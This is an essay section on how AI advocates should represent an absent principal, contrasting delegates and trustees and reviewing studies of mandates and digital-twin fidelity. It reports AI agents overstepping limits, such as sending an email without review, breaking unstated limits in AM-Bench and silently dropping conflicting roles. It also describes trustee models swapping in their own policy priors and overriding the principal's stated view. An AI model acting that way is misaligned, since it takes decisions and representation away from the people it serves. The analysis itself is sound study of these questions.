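A defender of delegates could reply that the advocate doesn't have to guess, because it could use a detailed model of Ana, built from interviews and her past decisions, to predict her response to each new argument. If the model predicts that she would say 75, the delegate argues for 75. Ana's judgment, as forecast by the model, still determines the position, and the advocate adds nothing of its own.

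This works reasonably well when the model forecasts an answer that Ana could give herself. If it predicts whether she would accept 95 years instead of 100, someone can wake her and check. A good record on such questions gives her some reason to trust the model on similar ones.

When the arguments are unfamiliar, it is unclear which Ana the model should predict. It could be Ana woken at night and given a two-sentence summary, Ana after a week of reading, or Ana after she has followed 200 days of debate and changed her mind twice. These versions of Ana may give different answers, and her instructions don't specify which one to use. The advocate has to choose, and its choice may settle the vote. No one can check the last prediction, because Ana will never have followed those 200 days of debate.

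The forecasts also build on one another, because Ana's view of the 31st argument would depend on what she made of the first 30. If each forecast has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 48 are right is about 9%. Many of the errors might be harmless, but neither Ana nor the advocate would know which ones.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two roles by how designers train a system. A delegate learns to imitate a person's past choices, while a trustee learns to maximise an estimate of the person's true welfare. This test is clear for survey questions and familiar policies, but past choices may not help much with an argument that nobody has made before.

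A better test for an advocate is whether its principal could confirm its answer in the time she has, without first becoming a different kind of thinker. If she could, the advocate is still a delegate, though a fallible one; if not, it is a trustee, even if it explains its decisions as predictions. Ana might still want a trustee, but she should give it the same limits as any other.

### What the principal would think after ideal reflection

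The most ambitious standard for a trustee is what its principal would think after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, sound reasoning and as much time as she liked. Fulay and colleagues mention a well-known version, the "extrapolated volition" that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. As they describe it, an AI would be aligned with the values people would reach if they knew more, reasoned better and thought for longer, not only with what they want now.

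The standard is attractive because it starts from Ana's values, not the advocate's, and avoids Burke's complaint about deciding before the discussion. Ana presumably wants her view on the planets to be right as well as to win. If one fact would make her abandon 80, an advocate that knows the fact and keeps arguing for 80 isn't helping her. A fast advocate also has time to reflect, which Ana lacks.

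The standard can justify almost any departure from what Ana thinks. The advocate could vote for 20 and tell her in the morning that a wiser Ana would have agreed. If she objects, it can dismiss the objection as coming from the less informed Ana, so nothing she says could show that it was wrong.

Her reflection may also have no single endpoint. The result could depend on which arguments she heard first, or on whether her attachment to untouched places counts as a value or a bias. If one reasonable method leads to 20 and another to 90, the advocate's choice of method determines the answer. The advocate may make that choice without noticing, since language models told to act as trustees have tended to drift towards their own default positions on contested policies.

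Deliberative polls raise a milder form of the same problem. In these polls, a random sample of people study an issue, discuss it and then answer questions about it. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result shows a hypothetical public will, or what people would think if they had a better chance to consider the matter. But at least real people have changed their minds in the poll. An advocate that reports the conclusions of an ideal Ana has no such evidence, so Revel and Pénigaud's objection to binding AI judgments applies to it even more strongly.

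Rejecting the standard entirely would be a mistake. If Ana had misread a travel time by a factor of ten, she would want her advocate to correct it, and that correction is a small idealisation. Departing from her actual view becomes harder to defend as the reflection gets longer and she could follow fewer of its steps. Pitkin's emphasis on reasons suggests that the advocate may change Ana's position only for reasons it can explain to the actual Ana in the time she has, and that if she rejects them, her answer stands.

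The drawback of this limit is that some correct arguments may take a year to understand, and those could never change Ana's vote. She could reduce the problem by letting the advocate explore such arguments and put them to the assembly, but not agree to anything because of them. An emulated copy of Ana could do the reflecting in her place, but it might end up with values she no longer recognised.

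### One new argument, three advocates

Suppose Ana is at 80 because she wants people to decide what the outer planets are for before anyone builds on them. She goes to bed, and about an hour later, 40 days into the night's debate, a member makes an argument that her instructions don't cover. The member says nobody can enforce a wait without guard stations, because the first rogue expedition will take what it likes. The member concludes that anyone who wants the planets left alone should vote to build a small station at each one now.

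| Advocate | What it says | What it does | What Ana finds in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict delegate | Ana is at 80 and has said nothing about stations | Abstains, or votes against the stations because they are a form of building | Her own position, with the new argument unanswered |
| Strict trustee | Waiting without guards would fail, and careful early settlement would be safer still | Votes for the stations and moves from 80 to 35 | A finished agreement and the reasons for it |
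| Mixed advocate | Ana's reason for waiting may favour stations, but would remote monitoring work, and who would control them? | Provisionally accepts stations without settlers, and otherwise stays at 80 | A draft agreement and a question |

If the argument is sound, the strict delegate has harmed Ana's cause by following her words. If it is a trick, and the member wants the stations as a foothold for settlers, the delegate has protected her by accident and the trustee may have given the planets away. When mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the trustee is the better choice if its judgment on new arguments is right more often than her old instructions are. Ana can't know whether it is until she has seen some of its judgments.

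The mixed advocate does reasonably well in both cases because it separates facts from values. It uses its own judgment on whether monitoring would work, where it may well know more than Ana, and relies on her stated reason to decide what the wait is meant to protect. When the strict trustee moved to 35, it also decided how much she should care about waiting.

The mixed advocate depends on the assembly being willing to accept a provisional agreement. If every vote is final, the advocate has to pick a side, and it should prefer the option that Ana would find easier to reverse. It might then vote for the stations, because a station without settlers can be dismantled, while a rogue expedition's damage may be permanent. If the stations were likely to attract settlers, it should vote against them.

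Other arguments are harder to separate. Another member might argue that an untouched planet has no value unless somebody is there to see it. The advocate has no fact to look up, and the argument disputes Ana's reason for waiting. The mixed advocate can raise objections and record the replies, but it should leave her at 80 until she has thought about the argument herself.

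## Writing the advocate's instructions

The mixed advocate did reasonably well because it used its own judgment on facts and deferred to Ana's values. To get an advocate like that, Ana has to write that division into its mandate before she goes to bed. A small change in her instructions can turn a language model from a delegate into a trustee.

### How the question changed the vote

Fulay and colleagues measured the effect of such a change. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a biography that included details such as age, job, income, religion and party. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on policies on behalf of each voter. The policies covered ten contested topics, such as abortion and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Each topic came in two opposing versions.

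A model acting as a delegate predicted how the person would vote. A model acting as a trustee scored how good a yes and a no would each be for the person, in the near and distant future, on a scale from 0 to 100. A formula then turned those scores into a vote. The researchers also recorded each model's prior on every policy.

On contested topics, trustees that favoured the long term voted with the model's prior more often than delegates did:

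| Model | Delegate's agreement with the prior | Long-term trustee's agreement with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support across the four models for more immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%. On the consensus topics, the votes mostly moved towards the experts' views. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

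The voters who disagreed with the models to begin with lost the most. Agreement with the models' prior on contested topics rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

Some results depended on the policy's wording. As a trustee, Claude Haiku moved towards its prior on the statement that people should eat less meat, but away from it on the statement that people should be free to eat as much as they want. It voted yes more often on both, so part of the shift may come from a tendency to score any proposal as beneficial. The immigration results are better evidence of a shift towards the prior, because three of the four models moved that way on both versions of the statement.

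These models are old, and a newer one might give quite different percentages. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether a delegate had predicted them correctly or a trustee had served them well.

### The weight that decides the vote

Fulay and colleagues used two formulas. The first divides the next 30 years into six five-year periods, and the model scores each one. If u₀ is the score for the first period and u₅ the score for the last, the total for a yes vote is:

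U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The total for no has the same form, and the trustee votes yes if the yes total is higher. The weight α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, all six periods count equally. At α = 0.5, the last period counts for about 3% as much as the first.

The second formula needs only two scores for each option:

U(yes) = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

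In this second formula α is the weight on the short term, so an α near 1 favours the short term, whereas in the first formula it favours the long term. The paper's captions are also inconsistent, since α is the weight on the short term in one, while in another α = 1 marks the trustee that favours the long term.

Suppose a model scores Ana's two options for the second formula. Settling now gets 55 for the short term and 45 for the long term, and waiting a century gets 30 and 70. The totals are then 45 + 10α for settling and 70 − 40α for waiting.

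| α | Settle now | Wait | Ana's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47 | 62 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 53 | 38 | Settle now |

The vote flips at α = 0.5, so whoever sets α decides the vote, even if everyone accepts all four scores. Under the paper's rule a tie counts as a no, so at exactly 0.5 the result depends on whether the motion is to settle or to wait. The two formulas also use α in opposite directions. An engineer who had read only about the first might set α to 0.9 to favour the long term, but under the second formula Ana's vote would then be to settle, by 54 to 34.

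α expresses how much the near future should count relative to the distant future, so it can't be measured, and Ana should set it herself. If the company that makes the advocate picks one value for every customer, it may decide thousands of votes at once. Fulay and colleagues warn that a widespread shift towards trustees could concentrate power among model providers.

Even with a well-chosen α, the scores have a problem, because the prompts asked what would benefit the voter. One invented voter, Margaret Thompson, was a staunch Republican in poor health who supported her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o judged that she might well vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believed in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored yes at 85 and 90 and no at 50 and 40, because she would receive the money, so yes wins at every value of α.

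Ana's advocate would make the same mistake if it scored the planets by what she stood to gain from them. The first formula would also leave out most of the reason for waiting a century, because it counts only the first 30 years.

### Sorting facts from values

The experiment seems to support dividing the work as the mixed advocate did. A trustee tends to bring in the model's opinions on questions of value, but it may help with questions of fact. For example, someone who opposes genetically modified food only because they mistakenly believe it is unsafe would probably want an advocate that did not rely on that belief.

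In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose something similar for AI agents in general. When success is a matter of preference, as in designing a logo, they think a human typically has to specify the values and give repeated feedback. Objective tasks can run under stricter contracts with a clear pass or fail. They did not test their framework.

The case for a trustee on facts is weaker than the carbon result suggests. The models' priors almost always matched the experts' view on the consensus topics, so a trustee that deferred to experts would have voted much like one that followed its own prior. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the experts agree and the model is wrong. GPT-4o mini also agreed with the experts less as a trustee than as a delegate, mainly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

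The consensus topics weren't purely factual either. Experts can establish that a vaccine is safe, but whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children also depends on how much weight to give parents' wishes. Most motions in Ana's assembly will also mix facts and values, so she needs to sort the parts of each question separately.

One way to do this is to ask whether people who agreed completely about what would happen could still disagree about what to do. If so, they disagree about a value. Whether a guard station would attract settlers within 50 years is a question of fact, though a hard one, while how bad that would be is a question of value. A long-term score of 70 for waiting combines both, so Ana can't tell how much of it comes from the forecast and how much from the model's values. The advocate should make the forecast and then apply weights that Ana has given it.

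Some value questions look like questions of definition. If the assembly bans "settlement" for a century, somebody has to decide whether a mine run by robots counts. An advocate could treat that as a technical matter and concede much of what Ana wanted to protect.

### What people regret delegating

People also care about which actions an agent takes without permission. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks. The agent found a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which file to submit as a final assignment. The students rated each task on five-point scales.

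Students trusted the agent least with the email (3.10), and their wish to be asked before it acted was by far the strongest there (4.65). The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet its trust score was 3.80 and its score for wanting to be asked was only 2.40. In that task the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before doing anything, whereas the email went to someone else and nobody could take it back.

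All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without checking first. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something its user would not have authorised, even if it did the job well.

The email task also had the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so output quality may explain some of the reaction. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the two tasks differed in several ways. Still, the comments were mostly about permission.

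A larger survey had similar results. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from travel booking to emotional support. In their written answers, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. They were less willing to delegate when they thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling. The survey covered nine areas of life but not politics, where people might want to keep more or less control than in those areas.

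A promise in Ana's assembly is more like the email than the file check, because other members will see it and act on it. The same is true of some things an advocate might say in debate. If the advocate reveals that Ana would settle for 60 years, she can't make the others forget it. Her mandate therefore has to limit what the advocate discloses as well as how it votes.

### A mandate in four parts

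Ana could divide her instructions like this:

| Part | What it covers | What Ana might write |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions | Her values, her reasons and the weights between them | Argue for waiting a century, because people should decide what the planets are for before anyone builds on them. Count harm in 90 years as heavily as harm in ten. |
| Questions left to its judgment | Facts, forecasts and tactics | Decide whether remote monitoring would work and which arguments to make first. |
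| Commitments it may never make | Actions that no offer can justify | Never accept anything permanent, limit my future votes, reveal the shortest wait I would accept or hand your role to another agent. |
| Events that oblige it to ask | Disputes about values and large concessions | Ask me if someone challenges my reason for waiting, if you want to accept less than 60 years, or before a final vote. |

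The fixed positions include reasons because an advocate given only the number 80 can't tell whether a new proposal, such as the guard stations, serves Ana's purpose.

The law treats some commitments as too serious for a general grant of authority. A power of attorney lets one person act for another, called the principal, and many American states base their rules for it on a shared model act. A Maine Legislature document on that act describes stricter requirements for granting powers that could use up the principal's property or change who is set to inherit it. Ana's list of forbidden commitments has a similar purpose, since it covers losses she could not recover later.

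The list of events that require the advocate to ask Ana has to be short. If each of the 48 new arguments in a night led to a one-minute question, Ana would wake every ten minutes, and the assembly would wait 33 days in total. She might also start saying yes without thinking. The mandate should specify what the advocate does until she replies, such as continuing to argue while voting against anything irreversible.

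OpenAI has already written similar rules for its own products. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to share a clear "scope of autonomy" that covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm too many trivial actions could train them to approve everything.

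The agent may not go outside its scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, and must ask for a wider scope instead. An advocate under this rule could not move Ana from 80 to 35 overnight on the grounds that she would be better off. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so Ana would be unwise to rely on the rule alone.

Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. Ana has to specify whether the limit runs on her clock or the advocate's. At k = 1,000, a 24-hour limit on her clock gives the advocate 1,000 days, while the same limit on the advocate's clock expires after 86 seconds of her time.

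### When the limits are vague or missing

Suppose Ana writes only that the advocate should be "reasonable about compromises". Waits of 30 and 95 years would both fit that instruction. An agent with unclear limits can appear to work normally, so she may not discover the problem until she reads the agreement.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this on 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions. They paired five recent models with four harnesses, meaning the software that manages a model's tools and information. In some of the 20,160 runs, they made the goal, the background information or the limits on permitted actions ambiguous, or left them out altogether. These are the results for limits:

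| Limits in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues judged the agents by limits that nobody had told them about and supplied tools that made those limits easy to break, so the 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience. The result matters because agents without the limits finished just as many tasks, so a user looking at completion rates would probably not have noticed the omission. When the goal was missing, agents finished only 13.8% of tasks, which the user would soon have noticed.

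Averaged over all the incomplete conditions, the agents asked for clarification in only about one run in ten with three of the harnesses, and in about one in four with the other. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted actions first, then the goal, then the information needed to reach it. Ana should likewise write the forbidden commitments before she works on her arguments, and replace "reasonable" with a number of years.

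Ana can't solve the problem by writing down everything she can think of. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks and found that models often guessed the ones a prompt left out, but the guesses were inconsistent and more likely to get worse after a model update. Putting every requirement into one prompt also hurt performance, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but Ana should still use the space for limits and values, let the advocate guess about style, and retest the mandate whenever the advocate's model changes.

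### When the instructions conflict

Ana might tell the advocate to keep every planet untouched and to make sure she is part of the final agreement. Both instructions are sensible, but they conflict if the assembly offers her a place in an agreement that opens two planets to settlers.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) studied how models handle conflicts like this by giving five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but half of their answers to an ordinary task never mentioned it.

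In 45% of the answers, the models followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those leaned to one side. The lean could be systematic. When the models had to be both buyer and seller, they took the buyer's side far more often. Another AI model classified the answers, so some of the subtler labels may be wrong. Larger models may also behave differently.

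*ConInstruct* (2025) also found that proprietary models were good at detecting conflicting constraints, and it warns against concluding from a model's usual response that it missed a conflict. Before the debate, Ana can therefore ask the advocate whether any of her instructions could conflict, have it describe a case in which they would, and then say which instruction takes priority. This takes a few minutes of her evening, when nobody is waiting.

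### When nobody foresaw the question

Some gaps will remain, however carefully Ana writes. Suppose that during the night a member proposes weighting votes by how many hours each member has spent thinking about the issue. Ana's vote would then count for about a thousandth of anyone else's. Her mandate covers planets but not voting rules. A strict delegate might abstain, and a trustee might decide the rule was fair.

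The rules for powers of attorney offer a useful default. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The agent must always stay within the authority the document grants. Under the same rule, an advocate would act as a delegate where it knew Ana's views and as a trustee where it didn't, but a gap in the mandate would never give it new powers.

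Ana's advocate could reasonably infer that she expects to keep her vote, so it should oppose the motion. If it had no idea what she would want, it could still argue, ask questions and wake her, but it could not agree to anything new on her behalf.

This default favours leaving things as they are, which other members could exploit. They might propose that the planets open to settlers in ten years unless the assembly decides otherwise, so that doing nothing gives them what they want. The preference for reversible outcomes should therefore override the default, even if that means voting for a change. In this case the advocate would vote to remove the ten-year deadline.

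## Teaching an advocate what its principal thinks

Ana's mandate makes the advocate a delegate wherever it knows her views. Those views won't all fit on a page of instructions, so the advocate also needs some record of her, such as an interview or a file of past answers. Researchers use the term "fidelity" for how closely an advocate's choices match the ones its principal would make. An advocate can score well on one measure of fidelity and badly on another.

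### The same decision, not the same words

One standard for an advocate is imitation, meaning that it should say what Ana would have said. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues for a different standard, under which an agent represents a person if the group reaches the same decision it would have reached with that person taking part.

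They think matching words is too strict a test because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. If Ana is blunt and her advocate is polite, the vote may still be the same. They think the test is also too lax, because small errors add up. A reply that differs slightly from Ana's draws a different response from the other members, and after many rounds the debate may end up somewhere she would never have taken it.

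Their measure compares the real participants with the same group after agents have replaced some or all of them. Let τ be a decision procedure, ω the outcome it produces, and Q(ω) a list of how good that outcome is for each participant. If E stands for the average over many runs, then:

gap = the largest difference, over every τ and Q considered, between E[Q(ω)] with the people and E[Q(ω)] with the agents

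A smaller gap means better representation. Taking the largest difference across the procedures considered protects someone in Ana's position. In a big assembly that decides by majority, one vote rarely matters, so even a hopeless advocate would usually leave the outcome unchanged. That advocate would fail if the procedures included one in which Ana's vote was decisive.

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on data from the Habermas Machine. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom had each written opinions on a divisive political question, criticised the machine's draft statement and received a revised one. The agents wrote only the critiques. The researchers gave each agent its person's opinion on the question and what that person had written about other questions. They made the agents by fine-tuning existing language models (training them further) on real critiques from 1,828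 people, then tested them on 462 others.

Final statements suited the participants significantly less well when the critiques came from models without this training. With fine-tuned agents, the loss was small or absent, even when agents replaced the whole group. The size of the agent also mattered. When one participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, the larger fine-tuned agent raised the same worry, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

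Another AI model, rather than the participants themselves, estimated how far each participant would have agreed with the new statements. The experiment also used only one procedure, which tended to ignore outlying critiques, so replacing one person's critique with a poor imitation did not change the final statement much. An advocate could therefore pass such a test while representing a lone dissenter badly, since the dissenter's own critique would probably have had little effect either.

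Elections can also produce a fair result without faithful advocates. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 real elections. The AI voters' choices differed from people's, but proportional voting methods still produced fair results overall. That might satisfy the assembly, but Ana would want to know whether her own vote was one of those the AI got wrong.

### What the advocate can learn from

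Researchers have tried five main sources of information:

| Method | What the advocate works from | What it asks of the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | Age, education, party and similar facts | A few minutes |
| Interview | A transcript of a long conversation | Up to two hours |
| Survey history | Answers to hundreds of fixed questions | Two hours or more, unless the answers already exist |
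| Stored memory | Notes that an agent keeps and updates | A little time, repeatedly |
| Fine-tuning | A model trained further on people's answers | Nothing beyond the answers |

In the best-known interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's survey answers.

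*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% people usually quote is the agents' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the agents got right. Participants took the survey again two weeks later and sometimes changed their answers, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by its participant's consistency. If Ana repeats 80% of her answers and her advocate matches 68%, the advocate scores 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because an advocate shouldn't lose points for missing an answer that Ana herself would change. Agents given only demographic information scored about 70% on this scale.

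Those agents ran on models that are now old. In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a rewritten version of the study using Claude Opus 5.5, along with a smaller open-weight model that they fine-tuned. These are the unadjusted figures:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers to other questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
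| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

These results are good news for Ana. With both the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 closed about 65% of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographics alone and the consistency of a person's own answers. Its predictions also seemed to reflect the individual. Park and colleagues compared its predictions for 200 people with those of a generic simulation that had no information about the person. When the model had the interview and survey answers instead of only demographics, its agreement with the generic simulation fell from 75% to 64%, and its agreement with the actual person rose from 61% to 73%.

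The interview could also be much shorter. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. If a new topic comes up mid-debate at k = 1,000, a two-hour interview takes 83 days of the assembly's time and a 24-minute one takes 17.

The interview and survey answers did not, however, help the model predict how participants played five economic games for real money, which tested things like trust and generosity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The model predicted that people would act more like players maximising their earnings than they did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without capturing how they act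 on them when something is at stake. An advocate that bargains for its principal, for example by trading years of waiting for untouched planets, needs to know both.

Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data first.

Survey histories also worked well in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built agents for 500 people from a German household survey that has run for 41 years. On 183 unseen questions, the best agents scored 78.8% on a measure that gives credit for near misses. All three models were more accurate when given a person's full set of past answers, as a raw list of questions and replies, than when given a written portrait of the person. Ana should therefore let her advocate keep her actual answers, not just a character sketch.

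### When personal data barely helps

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less reason for optimism. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They and their digital twins then took part in 19 new studies on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes.

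Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The correlation column shows how well the twins reproduced the differences between people on each question, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
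| All the personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Hundreds of extra answers did improve the correlation, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

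Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, give a reason for the pattern. They split every answer into the average person's answer to that question and the individual's deviation from it. In four public datasets, language models were good at predicting which questions get high answers on average, but their predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in individuals' deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

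A market researcher can use the model to estimate what people think on average without polling them. That advantage doesn't help Ana, who isn't sending an advocate to report what people generally think.

No advocate could predict the deviations if they were mostly noise, so Ahn and colleagues measured how stable they were, using a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They estimate that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to one person and one question, as when a cautious person with conventional tastes has one radical opinion about zoos. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers.

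Fine-tuning a model on earlier answers from the participants in Peng's study raised the variation in its predictions for each question from 63% to 93% of the variation in the human answers. The predictions looked more like the opinions of a real crowd, which would make it easy to miss that they matched the actual individuals less well. The question-specific variation that the model recovered fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71.

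Fine-tuning helped in the study by Park and colleagues, probably because their model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was later tested on, while the model in Peng's study had trained on different questions. Ana's advocate will often be in a less favourable position, like Peng's model, because nobody has yet answered questions about an argument that a member has just invented.

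Subject matter probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The General Social Survey asks about religion, work and politics, which people tend to bring up when they talk about their lives. Peng's studies covered a much wider range of topics. When Ahn and colleagues separately analyzed ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about 24% of the stable, question-specific variation. On 29 other questions it recovered less than 1%. A debate about settling planets is closer to the policy questions, which is encouraging, but a model that recovers 24% would still miss most of what is distinctive about Ana.

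Park and colleagues also used a much newer model. Their result is a reason to expect better advocates, though Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 on the data from Peng's studies.

### How a high score can hide a missing person

Suppose Ana answers 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. On 18 of them she is within 4 points of the average person. On the other two, which concern untouched planets, she is 50 points away. Compare an advocate that always gives the average answer with one that has learned something about Ana but is 10 points off on every question:

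| Advocate | Accuracy on the 18 ordinary questions | Accuracy on the 2 unusual questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the average answer | 96% | 50% | 91.4% |
| Has learned about Ana | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The average answer scores best overall, although it contains no information about Ana and is useless on the two questions she cares about most. Most people are typical in most ways, so a test that counts every question equally mainly measures knowledge of what is typical.

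Group statistics can hide the problem even better. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling the twins' answers among different people would leave the group's average and spread unchanged. Ana's advocate could be arguing for a stranger's views, and no poll of the whole assembly would reveal it. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled predictions this way, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, which suggests that the model had been using a little information about each person.

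Advocates tend to misjudge unusual people most. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked several older models to fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would, based on that person's social media posts. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, the models' answers often stayed close to the centre, and providing more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. An advocate that made the same error might place Ana at 65 when she is at 80, conceding 15 points before negotiation began.

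Agents also seldom answer "Don't know". In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, agents given a person's other survey answers were asked a question about risk, and they never gave that reply or declined to answer. Under Ana's mandate, the advocate must wake her in certain cases, but that instruction helps little if the advocate can't tell when it is guessing.

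### Stored memory on a working platform

Most of these studies tested agents on questionnaires. Habermolt, the public website that Low and colleagues built, put agents into open-ended debates. Each agent interviews its user and saves what it judges worth keeping in a plain text memory, which it takes to every debate. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes a short opinion on its user's behalf, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the available statements. The platform combines the rankings to pick a winner.

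A user can also send the agent to a particular debate, and the agent interviews them on the topic before the debate. Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote from memory alone with opinions written after a topic interview. They measured how similar the opinions within each debate were by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 for identical texts.

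| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the platform's own agents | 0.745 | 766 |
| By agents that users ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After a topic interview | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory opened with the words "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. In general, agents with more text about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

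Low and colleagues suspect that the agents' opinions reflected the model's prior when they should have reflected the users' views. Agents running elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform, so the problem may not be specific to one company's model. The evidence is thin, though. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions also don't necessarily mean that the agents misrepresented their users, because people who agree should have advocates that sound alike.

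Even so, Ana would do better to spend half an hour talking about the outer planets than to hand over ten years of diaries. She should also convey her views accurately the first time, because few Habermolt users ever went back to correct an agent. Low and colleagues recommend storing memory as separate entries that a user can edit one at a time and trace to the opinions they influenced. Ana could then correct one wrong entry about robot mines without rewriting her whole profile.

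### How well people do the same job

Human representatives often misjudge what their principals want, so the bar for an AI advocate is lower than one might expect. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their stand-ins tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Stand-ins chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

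Later evidence on whether discussion helps is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which the median agreement was 71%. In one, accuracy was 29% higher on average when there had been prior discussion. In another, stand-ins did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* describes research on couples in which advance planning did not predict how accurately people reported a partner's wishes.

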